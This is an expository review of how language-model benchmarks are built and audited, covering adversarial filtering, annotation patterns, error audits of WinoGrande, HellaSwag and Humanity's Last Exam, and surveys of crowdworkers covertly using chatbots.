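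In a revised version of the study, Phang and colleagues (2022) added test sets altered by TextFooler, which changes words to mislead a model. They report that all three methods made tests harder and could make rankings unstable, and they advise researchers to "tread carefully" when using them for evaluation.

### Tests with newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms some of this pattern. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repetition. It applied AFLite to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. The filter used a text-embedding model that was given only the answers, and it deleted the ten most predictable pairs per round.

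Namjoo and colleagues then compared the ranking of 14 language models on the filtered questions with their ranking on all 790. When 476 questions were left, the rank correlation was 0.951 after AFLite and 0.945 after random deletion. At three other sizes, AFLite also changed the order about as much as random deletion did. This differs sharply from the SNLI and MNLI results, likely for several reasons. The adversary was not among the 14 models. Those models ranged from very small to 14 billion parameters, which made them easier to rank. The adversary also never saw the questions, so it could delete pairs whose wording gave the answer away but not pairs that required knowing the question.

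AFLite removed only some of the clues. Namjoo and colleagues measured these with a classifier that used six surface features, such as answer length and the number of negations. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715 on the full set and 0.603 after AFLite, where guessing gives 0.5. Their own filter, which targets the six features directly, lowered the AUC to 0.528. But it kept only one of ten questions on politics and three of sixteen on nutrition, compared with 78 of 100 on general misconceptions. True answers about misconceptions often begin with "no", so removing that clue also removed many of the questions on some topics.

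*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* used a large language model as the adversary. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the four answer options of each legal exam question eight times, in random order and without the question. The researcher deleted the items that the model got right at least five times, about a third of the 11,990. When 18 other models saw only the options of the remaining items, 14 scored within about three percentage points of what their preference for certain option positions would give them. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6, which still answered about half of the items correctly. Such a filter therefore stops models about as strong as the adversary from answering from the options alone, but does not reliably stop stronger ones.

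*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a set of questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five leading models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question, which had to pass a similar test, and ended up with 315 families of five questions.

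Four people answered the original question of each family, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The researchers dropped the 64 families whose original question fewer than three people solved. An audit of the other 251 removed 115 (46%) for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. The share of faulty questions is lower, since one bad original was enough to remove all five questions in a family. There was no comparison set of questions written without the models, so the faults can't all be attributed to selecting questions that models failed.

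*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions that its organisers accepted only if leading models failed them. The researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. People also make more mistakes when writing such difficult questions, so again the filter may account for only part of the errors.

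After the audit, the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* no longer showed the link between difficulty and disagreement that Phang and colleagues had found. Models correctly answered 89% of the questions that all four people had solved and 93% of those that three had solved. The reviewer attributed all the remaining human errors to the people answering rather than to unclear questions. People scored 90.8% on the final questions, but keeping only questions that at least three in four people had solved guarantees a score of at least 75%.

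Kelly and colleagues finished collecting the questions in July 2026, but by November the five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out after collection ended, and none of the 18 was among the models that the questions had to defeat, so the comparison should suffer less from the direct penalty that Phang and colleagues measured. However, the researchers used answers from tested models in the audit and in choosing which variants to drop. To separate the models, they used a stricter score, which gives credit for a family of four questions only if the model gets all four right on each of four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra was 6.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on single answers and 29.4 points ahead on the stricter score. It makes the test harder without deleting any questions, but one wrong reference answer makes every accurate model fail the whole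 family.

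## Audits of released benchmarks

A single wrong reference answer affects a strict score more than a lenient one, so it matters how many wrong answers remain in a benchmark after its release. Researchers audit published benchmarks by checking the finished questions for faults that the makers missed. They have audited both benchmarks whose annotators followed written rules and benchmarks whose questions a model helped to select.

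### Questions that copy the samples

People who write benchmark questions usually see a few sample questions first. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) investigated how closely writers follow these samples. They obtained the annotation instructions for 14 benchmarks, and each set of instructions contained fewer than 20 samples. For each benchmark, they read the samples to find recurring phrases of two or more words, merged nearly identical phrases and called the most common one the dominant pattern. They then used a program to count how often that pattern occurred in the finished data.

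On average, 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the questions that workers wrote followed the dominant pattern. The table gives some of the percentages.

| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Samples | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | "What is the name" | 36.4 | 57 | 60 |
| DROP | "How many" yards, points, field goals, etc. | 70 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| MC-TACO, event duration | "How long did", "How long was", etc. | 100 | – | 87.6 |
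| CosmosQA | "What is", "What may", etc. | 87.5 | 45.1 | 38.4 |
| WinoGrande | "because the", "so the", "but the", etc. | 73.7 | 63.4 | 63.1 |

Quoref is meant to test whether a reader can track which person or thing each expression in a text refers to. Four of its 11 sample questions ask for a name, as do well over half of the finished questions. The problem is that most of the benchmark tests one narrow version of the skill. The pattern isn't an annotation artifact, because the words "What is the name" don't reveal the name. In five of the 14 benchmarks, including Quoref, a pattern from the samples was more common in the finished questions than in the samples themselves.

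Some of the patterns are weaker evidence than others that the instructions biased annotators. Many English questions begin with "What is" or "What did" whatever the instructions contain, so 45% may be close to the natural rate for CosmosQA. A WinoGrande sentence has to give a reason or a contrast involving one of two people or objects, which is hard to do without "because the" or "but the". Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own samples. They accept that nobody has a collection of natural questions to compare with.

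Their better evidence is a small experiment. They asked graduate students in language processing to write five questions each from the Quoref and MC-TACO instructions, with and without the samples. Ten responded. "How long" questions made up 68% of the MC-TACO questions when the students saw samples and 38% when they didn't. For Quoref, "What is the name" fell from 32% to 8%. Without samples the students also used about twice as many different patterns. The samples clearly influenced the questions, but ten people writing five questions each are too few to show by how much. Part of the MC-TACO pattern also comes from the task, since "How long" is the obvious way to ask about a duration and still made up 38% of the questions without samples.

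To measure the effect on scores, Parmar and colleagues trained models on the full training data of seven benchmarks and tested them separately on questions with and without the pattern. The smaller models averaged an F1 score of 56.4 with the pattern and 52.4 without it, and the larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4. Quoref had one of the widest gaps, with the smaller model scoring 86.7 with the pattern and 73.1 without it. Since 60% of the test questions follow the pattern, that model's overall score is about 81, eight points above its score on the other questions. But questions that ask for a name may be easier than others.

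DROP suggests that scores also depend on which types of question a model trained on. A model trained only on questions with the pattern scored 75.7 on those and 31.8 on the rest. When trained on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. The first model evidently did worse on the other questions because it had never trained on them, not because they were harder. Today, the finding applies less to language models that don't train on a benchmark's own questions, since they can't specialise in its most common type.

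### Writers whom a model can recognise

Writers also have habits that don't come from the instructions. Geva and colleagues found that BERT scored higher when its input named each question's writer, and they also tested whether it could identify the writer. They trained it to name the five most productive writers in each dataset and to label everyone else "other". Its F1 scores for the five were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, a set of 11,096 multiple-choice questions. On OpenBookQA, it scored 0.8 for the person who wrote about a quarter of the dataset. On MNLI, all five scores were below 0.5.

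Recognising a writer helps a model only if the writer's style correlates with the right answers. BERT's scores with and without writers' names suggest that it sometimes does. Adding the names raised accuracy on OpenBookQA and, by 1.6 points, on MNLI. The 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Models also did worse on questions from writers who were missing from the training data, but those writers might have written harder questions. To test this, Geva and colleagues held out all of one writer's questions, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set, deleting other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were just hard, adding a few of them should make little difference. On both question-answering sets, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for each of the five most productive writers, while on MNLI it barely changed. The added examples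 may have taught the model a writer's favourite topics as well as their phrasing, but either would inflate a test score.

The largest drop for unseen writers, 23 points on OpenBookQA, was measured on only about 45 questions and varied a good deal between runs. The model also scored 12 to 19 points lower on the other four groups of unseen writers, so it clearly does worse on questions from people whose writing it has not seen. Geva and colleagues recommend that nobody who writes training questions should write test questions. This rule is easy to follow because it requires only a record of who wrote each question.

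### Sentences in WinoGrande that break its rules

WinoGrande had written rules, human checks and an automated filter. Two of the people behind the original Winograd Schema Challenge, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, were among the researchers who later reviewed it. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that many of the sentences that survived the filter are not valid Winograd schemas, and they give examples of several faults:

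- Word association can give the answer. A doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the solver has to say which of them had terrible nerves.
- The sentence can contain the answer. A waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one or the other "were square".
- The sentence can be hard to follow. George chooses knives over guns for a duel because one of the two weapons "could partially injure them".

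They give no count, so "many" is only their impression, and they hold the format to a strict standard. A sentence can break the rules for a Winograd schema and still require common sense, but the first two examples require hardly any.

AFLite missed them because it finds only clues that recur across the dataset. It would not detect a link between "anxiety" and "nerves" that matters in one sentence. The three workers who checked each question were supposed to catch such links.

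Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that a third of the questions that survived AFLite had lost their twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The size of the filter's cut is compatible with both figures. AFLite kept 12,282 of 47,000 questions, or 26%, so about 74% of the survivors would have lost their twin if it had treated twins as unrelated questions. The 56% is more credible, because Kocijan and colleagues knew the earlier figure, counted again and corrected it. The data are public, so anyone could check the count.

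The share of unpaired questions affects what a score means. A model that ignores the word that differs between twins gets exactly half of the questions in complete pairs right, but in theory it could get every unpaired question right. Such a model could score up to 67% if a third of the questions are unpaired, and up to 78% if 56% are. A real model would score well below these limits, because the filter removed the most predictable questions.

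### HellaSwag without the question

HellaSwag combines real text from video captions and WikiHow with wrong endings that GPT wrote and that passed a filter. For *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read all 10,042 questions in the validation set. Many people use this set for testing because the test set isn't public. The researchers told Claude which ending was supposed to be correct and asked whether the text was grammatical and made sense, and whether other endings were just as good. The table shows the percentage of questions with each fault.

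| Fault | All questions | From video captions | From WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical opening | 39.7 | 95.7 | 12.9 |
| Ungrammatical correct ending | 6.1 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| At least one ungrammatical wrong ending | 39.4 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| At least one nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5 | 71.1 | 90.9 |
| Another ending as good as the correct one | 21.1 | 31.3 | 16.3 |
| Wrong ending marked as correct | 3.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
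| No sensible ending | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.2 |

Claude rated only 4.9% of the questions as high quality. That standard is very strict, since HellaSwag's wrong endings were meant to seem absurd to people. An earlier review of 300 questions, cited by Chizhov and colleagues, found errors in 36%. The figures in the table also come from a single model's judgement. Of these, the 21.1% harms scoring most, because a model that picks an equally good ending gets no credit.

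An absurd ending is a fault if it looks absurd even without the opening. To test for this fault, Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening and had ten models choose an ending by the probability they assigned to its text. Eight of the models were small, with one to two billion parameters, and two had 32 billion. On average, 68% of their choices were the same as with the whole question. All ten models got about 18% of the questions right without the opening.

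Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases, which is too strong. A model may be able to find the answer from either the endings or the opening, so we can't tell which it used when it makes the same choice in both tests. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. With the opening replaced by filler text ("Lorem ipsum dolor"), the larger Qwen model chose the right ending about 63% of the time, compared with 84% for the full question and 25% for guessing. The endings alone therefore add about 38 points over guessing, and the opening adds another 21. On the questions where Claude thought that no ending made sense, the two larger models still picked the ending marked correct 70% to 83% of the time, possibly because they recognised the one a person had written.

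The models often made the same wrong choice with and without the opening, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that they had memorised the right answers.

In a later version of the study, Chizhov and colleagues turned these checks into a software package and ran it on other benchmarks. PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task will work. They used the English part of Global PIQA, a manually corrected, multilingual version of PIQA. The table shows the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

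| Benchmark | Guessing | Whole question | Options only | Questions with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 35% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 39% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 20% |
| Global PIQA | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% | 3% |

WinoGrande passes the options-only test because its options are two names or nouns, which don't reveal the answer by themselves. Gemma also scored only nine points above guessing with the whole sentence, so removing the sentence could not have lowered its score much. The comparison between the two versions of PIQA is more informative, although the English part of Global PIQA has only 100 questions. Correcting the questions by hand removed most of the grammar errors, but Gemma could still answer about as many correctly as before without seeing the question. Gemma may be able to recognize a bad way to do a task without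 knowing what the task is. If so, the high scores partly reflect knowledge of the physical world, which PIQA is supposed to test.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025 the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular exam covering many academic subjects. In response, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions written by academics and other specialists. Questions had to be original, unambiguous and hard to look up. Before anyone could submit a question, the organisers' system tested it on several leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback on the remaining questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. After publication, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

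The first widely reported audit came from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own agent and independent experts to examine the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

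The organisers then checked a health-focused subset themselves. Their experts disagreed with the official answer in about 18% of cases, or 25% under a counting method they considered close to FutureHouse's, so the two estimates are closer than 18% and 29% suggest. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found 16 bad reference answers among 99 physics questions. These were not a random sample, because the researchers had picked questions with exact answers that required several steps of reasoning. They dropped another 11 during later labelling, some of which were ill-posed or contradicted themselves, so 16% is probably too low for the share with some serious fault.

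The most thorough review is by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, a team from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. They went through all 2,500 questions in two stages:

1. Outside experts judged whether each question, its answer and its worked solution were correct. Several models also attempted the question eight times each, and in-house experts made the final decision. This stage approved 668 questions without changes.
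2. For questions with repairable faults, two separate expert teams each proposed a correction that kept the original purpose, and in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 corrected questions.

The remaining 689 are "uncertain", often because checking them would need rarer expertise or assumptions that experts dispute. These numbers don't mean that nearly three quarters of the exam is faulty, since many corrections affected only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring.

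The scores of Zhai and colleagues give a better estimate of how many questions had faults that affected scoring. They tested models on the text-only questions before and after correction, and separately on those where the question or the answer had changed:

| Model | Whole set, original | Whole set, corrected | Faulty questions, original | Faulty questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
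| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the whole set and 29.9 on the faulty questions. If the corrections explain the entire gain, the faulty questions make up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. These estimates agree well with the audits of individual subjects, and they don't count any wrong answers among the "uncertain" questions.

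One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model proposes the next words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of proposals to expect the second model to accept if the two models are identical. The official answer was slightly less than 1, because of rounding differences in the hardware, but the correct answer is exactly 1. If a model had correctly answered 1, the system would have counted this as a mistake, and the question would have passed the difficulty test.

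The example also helps explain why all seven models in the table scored higher on the corrected questions than on the corrected set as a whole, in some cases by more than ten points. Some of those questions were probably never very hard, and would have failed the exam's entry test if their original answers had been right. Models also took part in the review, so some of the new answers may lean towards the answers models tend to give.

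The corrections did not change the order of the seven models, except to separate two that had been tied. Phan and colleagues reported that models gave wrong answers with high confidence, but some of this apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that had been marked wrong. The corrections cut GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, from 63 to 28 on the faulty questions and from 45 to 36 on the whole set.

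These scores are from February 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since. If 18% to 29% of the answers in every subject were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score only about 71% to 82% on the uncorrected exam.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues also built a benchmark from questions that models had missed, but their questions are meant to be easy for anyone. They took failures that people had shared on social media after model releases, such as miscounted objects and trick questions with a false premise, sorted them into 23 basic skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and it had to seem absurd that a leading model could fail it.

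Easy questions take much less effort to check than doctoral-level ones. Four people attempted every original question, usually in under three minutes each, and the researchers could then review the questions themselves. The checks removed every question for three of the 23 skills (analogies, judging probabilities and arithmetic with dates). The remaining 544 questions form 136 families of four, and 58% of them include images.

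The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the score for consistency. To calculate this score, Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The result is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The score for a family is the product of the results for its four questions. A model that makes a single mistake in its 24 attempts at a family therefore gets only a third of the credit, which is how a model can be right 97% of the time and still lose 14 points.

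The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% for consistency, a loss equivalent to about ten families. Ten wrong reference answers, each in a different family, would account for the whole loss, so the remaining faults matter a great deal. To look for them, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the models under test, read one failed response from each model for each question it got wrong. It judged that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might be correct or defensible. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 18% or 29% for Humanity's Last Exam, which are shares of questions rather than of answers marked wrong.

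Some failures are hard to interpret. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, failing 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three questions had only 11 failures combined. The question may expose a weakness that nearly all models share, or it may have a flaw that the manual review missed. The scores would look the same in either case.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

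The benchmarks written to rules had repetitive questions whose writers could be recognised. Those selected by models had wrong answers and pairs of questions that had been split up, and the right endings in HellaSwag could be picked out without the context. Part of this contrast comes from what the auditors checked. Parmar and colleagues counted phrases, the audits of Humanity's Last Exam checked answers, and none did both. WinoGrande had both kinds of problem, since its workers repeated the pattern in their instructions and its filter then split up many of their pairs.

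A more even comparison is with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that people wrote without an adversary model. Chizhov and colleagues cite a review that found serious errors in at least 5% of it. That 5% is at most a third of the error rates estimated for Humanity's Last Exam. But school mathematics is much easier to get right than research-level biology, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial selection.

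The auditors of Humanity's Last Exam mostly attribute its wrong answers to the rule that models had to fail each question. If the models could answer 90% of the sound submissions, a 4% error rate among all submissions would be enough to produce a 29% error rate among the questions that passed the filter. But hurried reviewing or the difficulty of the subjects could produce the same result, and an audit of the finished exam alone can't show which cause is responsible.

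Auditors can also misjudge what caused a flaw. Chizhov and colleagues suggest that the openings of HellaSwag's video questions are ungrammatical because GPT generated them. But GPT wrote only the wrong endings, and the openings came from captions written before any model or filter was applied to the data.

To find the cause, researchers have to compare items that went through a step with items that didn't. The students who wrote questions with and without samples provide a very small comparison of this kind. Filtered benchmarks would allow a larger one if their makers kept the items that the filter removed. Sakaguchi and colleagues published the 31,690 questions that AFLite deleted, so someone could judge random samples of the kept and deleted questions by the same criteria, without knowing which group each question came from. The equivalent for Humanity's Last Exam would be to check the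 answers to the questions that the organisers rejected because models got them right.

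## Surveys and field studies of the people who write the data

Designers who hire crowdworkers assume that people will write the examples. The workers who wrote SNLI and WinoGrande had no practical alternative, but since late 2022 a worker paid a fixed fee per sentence has been able to paste the task into a chatbot such as ChatGPT and submit its answer. The designer then gets undeclared machine text, without the checks that researchers apply when they generate questions openly.

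### What researchers have seen in their own data

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about this problem ("LLM" stands for large language model). They ran the survey online from August 2025 to March 2026, advertised it on social media and mailing lists, and wrote to researchers with recent papers related to crowdsourcing. Of the 401 people who opened it, 162 finished, and the team analysed 155 responses. Most respondents worked in engineering fields, a category that included language processing, and more than half worked in Europe.

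Of the 155 researchers, 100 had collected free text through crowdsourcing, and 44 of those had noticed machine-written answers in their data. This share doesn't measure how much of the text came from models, because a researcher who noticed one such answer in ten studies counts as much as one who had to throw away half a dataset. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. Less experienced researchers may have overlooked such text or run fewer studies.

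Most of the 44 relied on their own judgement. Twenty-eight noticed a writing style typical of AI, and 28 noticed unusually fast completion. Fourteen noticed that different workers' answers were very similar, nine heard about the AI use from the workers themselves, and only five used detection software.

Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions. Of those 31, 21 warned workers against using models, 19 included questions to check that workers were paying attention, and 10 disabled copying and pasting. The abstract's remark that "half were unsure what precautions to take" refers to five of the ten who expected the problem but took no precautions. After finding machine-written answers, 25 researchers deleted them, while six kept them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected submissions, and 13 took no action against the workers.

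Researchers who had encountered the problem had more reason to answer the survey, so 44% may be too high for the whole field. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

### The summarising experiments of 2023

The best-known measurement is a small one. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They chose the task because people find it laborious and models find it easy, so the result probably overstates model use in other kinds of work. They detected machine text as follows:

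1. They took 128 summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and had ChatGPT write 320 more.
2. They trained a small language model to tell the two apart. It was right about 99% of the time on summaries it had not seen.
3. They ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It rated 21 of them (46%) as more likely machine-written than not, and 15 (33%) as machine-written with at least 98% probability.
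4. They compared the results with a log of the workers' keystrokes. Five people had typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and the classifier rated all five summaries as human.

The 95% confidence intervals are 31% to 61% for the looser threshold and 20% to 45% for the stricter one, so the true share could be from a fifth to three fifths. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for errors the classifier may make on text that workers edited or generated with different prompts. The check for false positives used only five summaries.

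A larger follow-up used Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 workers in July 2023 and estimated that 33% to 35% of the summaries came from models, depending on the counting method. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. The table shows the percentage of model use in four of these versions, according to three measures. The "strict signs" are an impossibly fast finish and pasted text that contains remnants of ChatGPT's web page.

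| Precaution | Classifier | Workers' own reports | Strict signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 |
| Direct request not to use models | 24.0 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Direct request, text shown as an image | 15.9 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Direct request, copying and pasting disabled | 15.8 | 9.1 | 0.0 |

Asking workers not to use a model and also making it harder to use one cut model use by a little over 40%, as estimated by the classifier. The request alone had little effect on the classifier's estimate, but it cut admissions from 15.8% to 3.0%, probably because people were less willing to admit to something they had been told not to do. Of 31 workers whose summaries showed the strict signs of model use, only 11 admitted it. Disabling copy and paste also removes the best evidence of model use, which is leftover pasted text. Each version had only about 80 workers, so differences of a few points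 between versions mean little.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most later estimates for Prolific are lower, even though chatbots have become much better and more popular since 2023. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports on 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. Researchers compared the number of keys each person pressed with the length of their answer and concluded that about 9% had not typed their own answers, despite measures to deter this.

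The broadest measurement comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and who shared their chat histories and work records. When a chat took place during a task, a language model judged whether ChatGPT had supplied part of the answer. It judged that this had happened in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%.

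Among the workers, 68.4% had done this at least once. That is compatible with the 1%, because each worker had made about 1,750 submissions on average. The share of people who have ever used a model is therefore a poor guide to how much of the data was produced with one. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of about 800 Prolific users surveyed had used a model to help with open questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) adds that fewer than one in ten said they did so very often.

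Self-reports of AI use may be far too low. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 other workers directly, 11.3% said they had used AI on a study. A method that hides individual answers gave 14.2%. But about 63% of these workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used AI on studies, as in the observed group, the true figure would be at least 43%. This comparison is rough because the observed workers had volunteered their chat histories and may differ from the rest.

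The 1% is probably too low for benchmarks. It is an average over all kinds of tasks, and assistance was more common in longer and better-paid ones. Writing test questions is that kind of task. Three quarters of the observed workers also used other chatbots, whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not collect. But they observed only regular ChatGPT users, which pushes the estimate up.

The distribution matters as much as the average, because 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A benchmark with 30 writers might have no one like them, or one who writes a tenth of the questions.

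Workers' use of AI can compromise labels as well as text. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which is the kind of work validators do. If validators consult a model, a benchmark's "human accuracy" is partly the model's own, which artificially narrows the measured gap between humans and models. Prolific's optional detector for chatbot answers covers only open questions. Researchers approved and paid for all 60 completed submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT despite instructions prohibiting AI.

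Mechanical Turk, the source of most of the datasets in the earlier experiments, looks much worse than Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms in mid-2025. They flagged people for suspected model use if they had copied the survey text and pasted text from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open question, or admitted using a model. This applied to 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

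Programs that complete whole surveys by themselves seem rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. The researchers detected automation in 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer elsewhere. Most of the automated respondents looked like old-fashioned scripts. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors. It also quotes a political scientist who objects that nobody outside Prolific can test the company's detector.

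### Whether the answers become more alike

All the studies that compared the texts found machine-assisted answers more uniform, but each comparison has a weakness. In the Prolific experiment of 2023, summaries flagged by a classifier scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, and the others scored 27.1%. However, the classifier had learned to recognise ChatGPT's usual style, so it would tend to pick out similar texts.

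Xu and Malkin avoided this problem by flagging people mainly for what they pasted. The flagged people's answers to one question had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the rest, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. But 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so this is nearly a comparison of two platforms.

Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers they generated with a language model, so they knew the source of each text. The generated answers were more alike and more positive. Workers who edit a chatbot's draft may produce more varied text than the generated answers.

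Greater uniformity would be a serious problem for a benchmark, because writers who use the same chatbot would share its habits. None of these studies tested whether covert model use creates clues to the labels. Ordinary quality checks are unlikely to reveal such use, since the flagged summaries from 2023 kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the others did (40.1% versus 31.2%).

### What a flag can establish

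Nobody in the crowd experiments knew for certain who had used a model, so the researchers could only compare imperfect signs. Two people who read Xu and Malkin's responses judged those of 11 participants flagged by the copy-and-paste rules to be human-written, and suspected six participants whom the rules had not flagged. Speed is a doubtful sign too. The flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference could be due to chance.

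A detector's value also depends on how common model use is. Suppose it catches 98% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 300 of 1,000 submissions come from a model, it flags 294 of those and seven written by people. If only ten come from a model, it flags about ten machine-written texts and ten human ones, so a researcher who rejected or blocked workers on this basis would be wrong about half the time.

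Detecting AI use is harder still in short texts. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys (2026)* points out that existing detectors are meant for long passages, whereas survey answers are short and often fragmentary. An NLI hypothesis of seven or nine words gives a detector even less text to work with.

### What expert writers earn

Benchmark makers can hire experts instead of anonymous crowds. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark (2026)* reports the pay for GPQA, a set of expert-written questions in three subjects. It also reports that the SuperGPQA team, whose benchmark has 26,529 questions, first opened the work to a broader crowd, then switched to experts after rejecting 63% of submissions. WinoGrande's validators had rejected 32%.

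*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge (2024)* gives the rates for LitQA, whose questions require reading a recent research paper. The only figure for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is second-hand. It comes from flying buttress, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who quotes a job advertisement by Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath.

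| Benchmark | Pay for writers |
|---|---|
| GPQA | About $95 an hour |
| LitQA | $50 an hour, later a fee per accepted question worth at least as much |
| FrontierMath | $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Prizes from a pool of $500,000 |

By comparison, crowdworkers earned $0.40 per WinoGrande pair in 2019, and each question in the baseline group of Nangia and colleagues' 2021 trial cost $1.75. Even the freelancers who wrote the reading questions for *QuALITY* (2021), most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, averaged $21.05 an hour.

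The prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam averages at most $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions. *EternalMath (2026)* reports that nearly 1,000 people contributed, so the average is about $500 per person. Phan and colleagues also offered co-authorship to everyone with an accepted question.

Collecting existing questions is much cheaper. For *INCLUDE-2.0 (2026)*, a multilingual benchmark, native speakers who gather exam questions earn $0.50 to $0.70 per question-answer pair, or can choose co-authorship instead.

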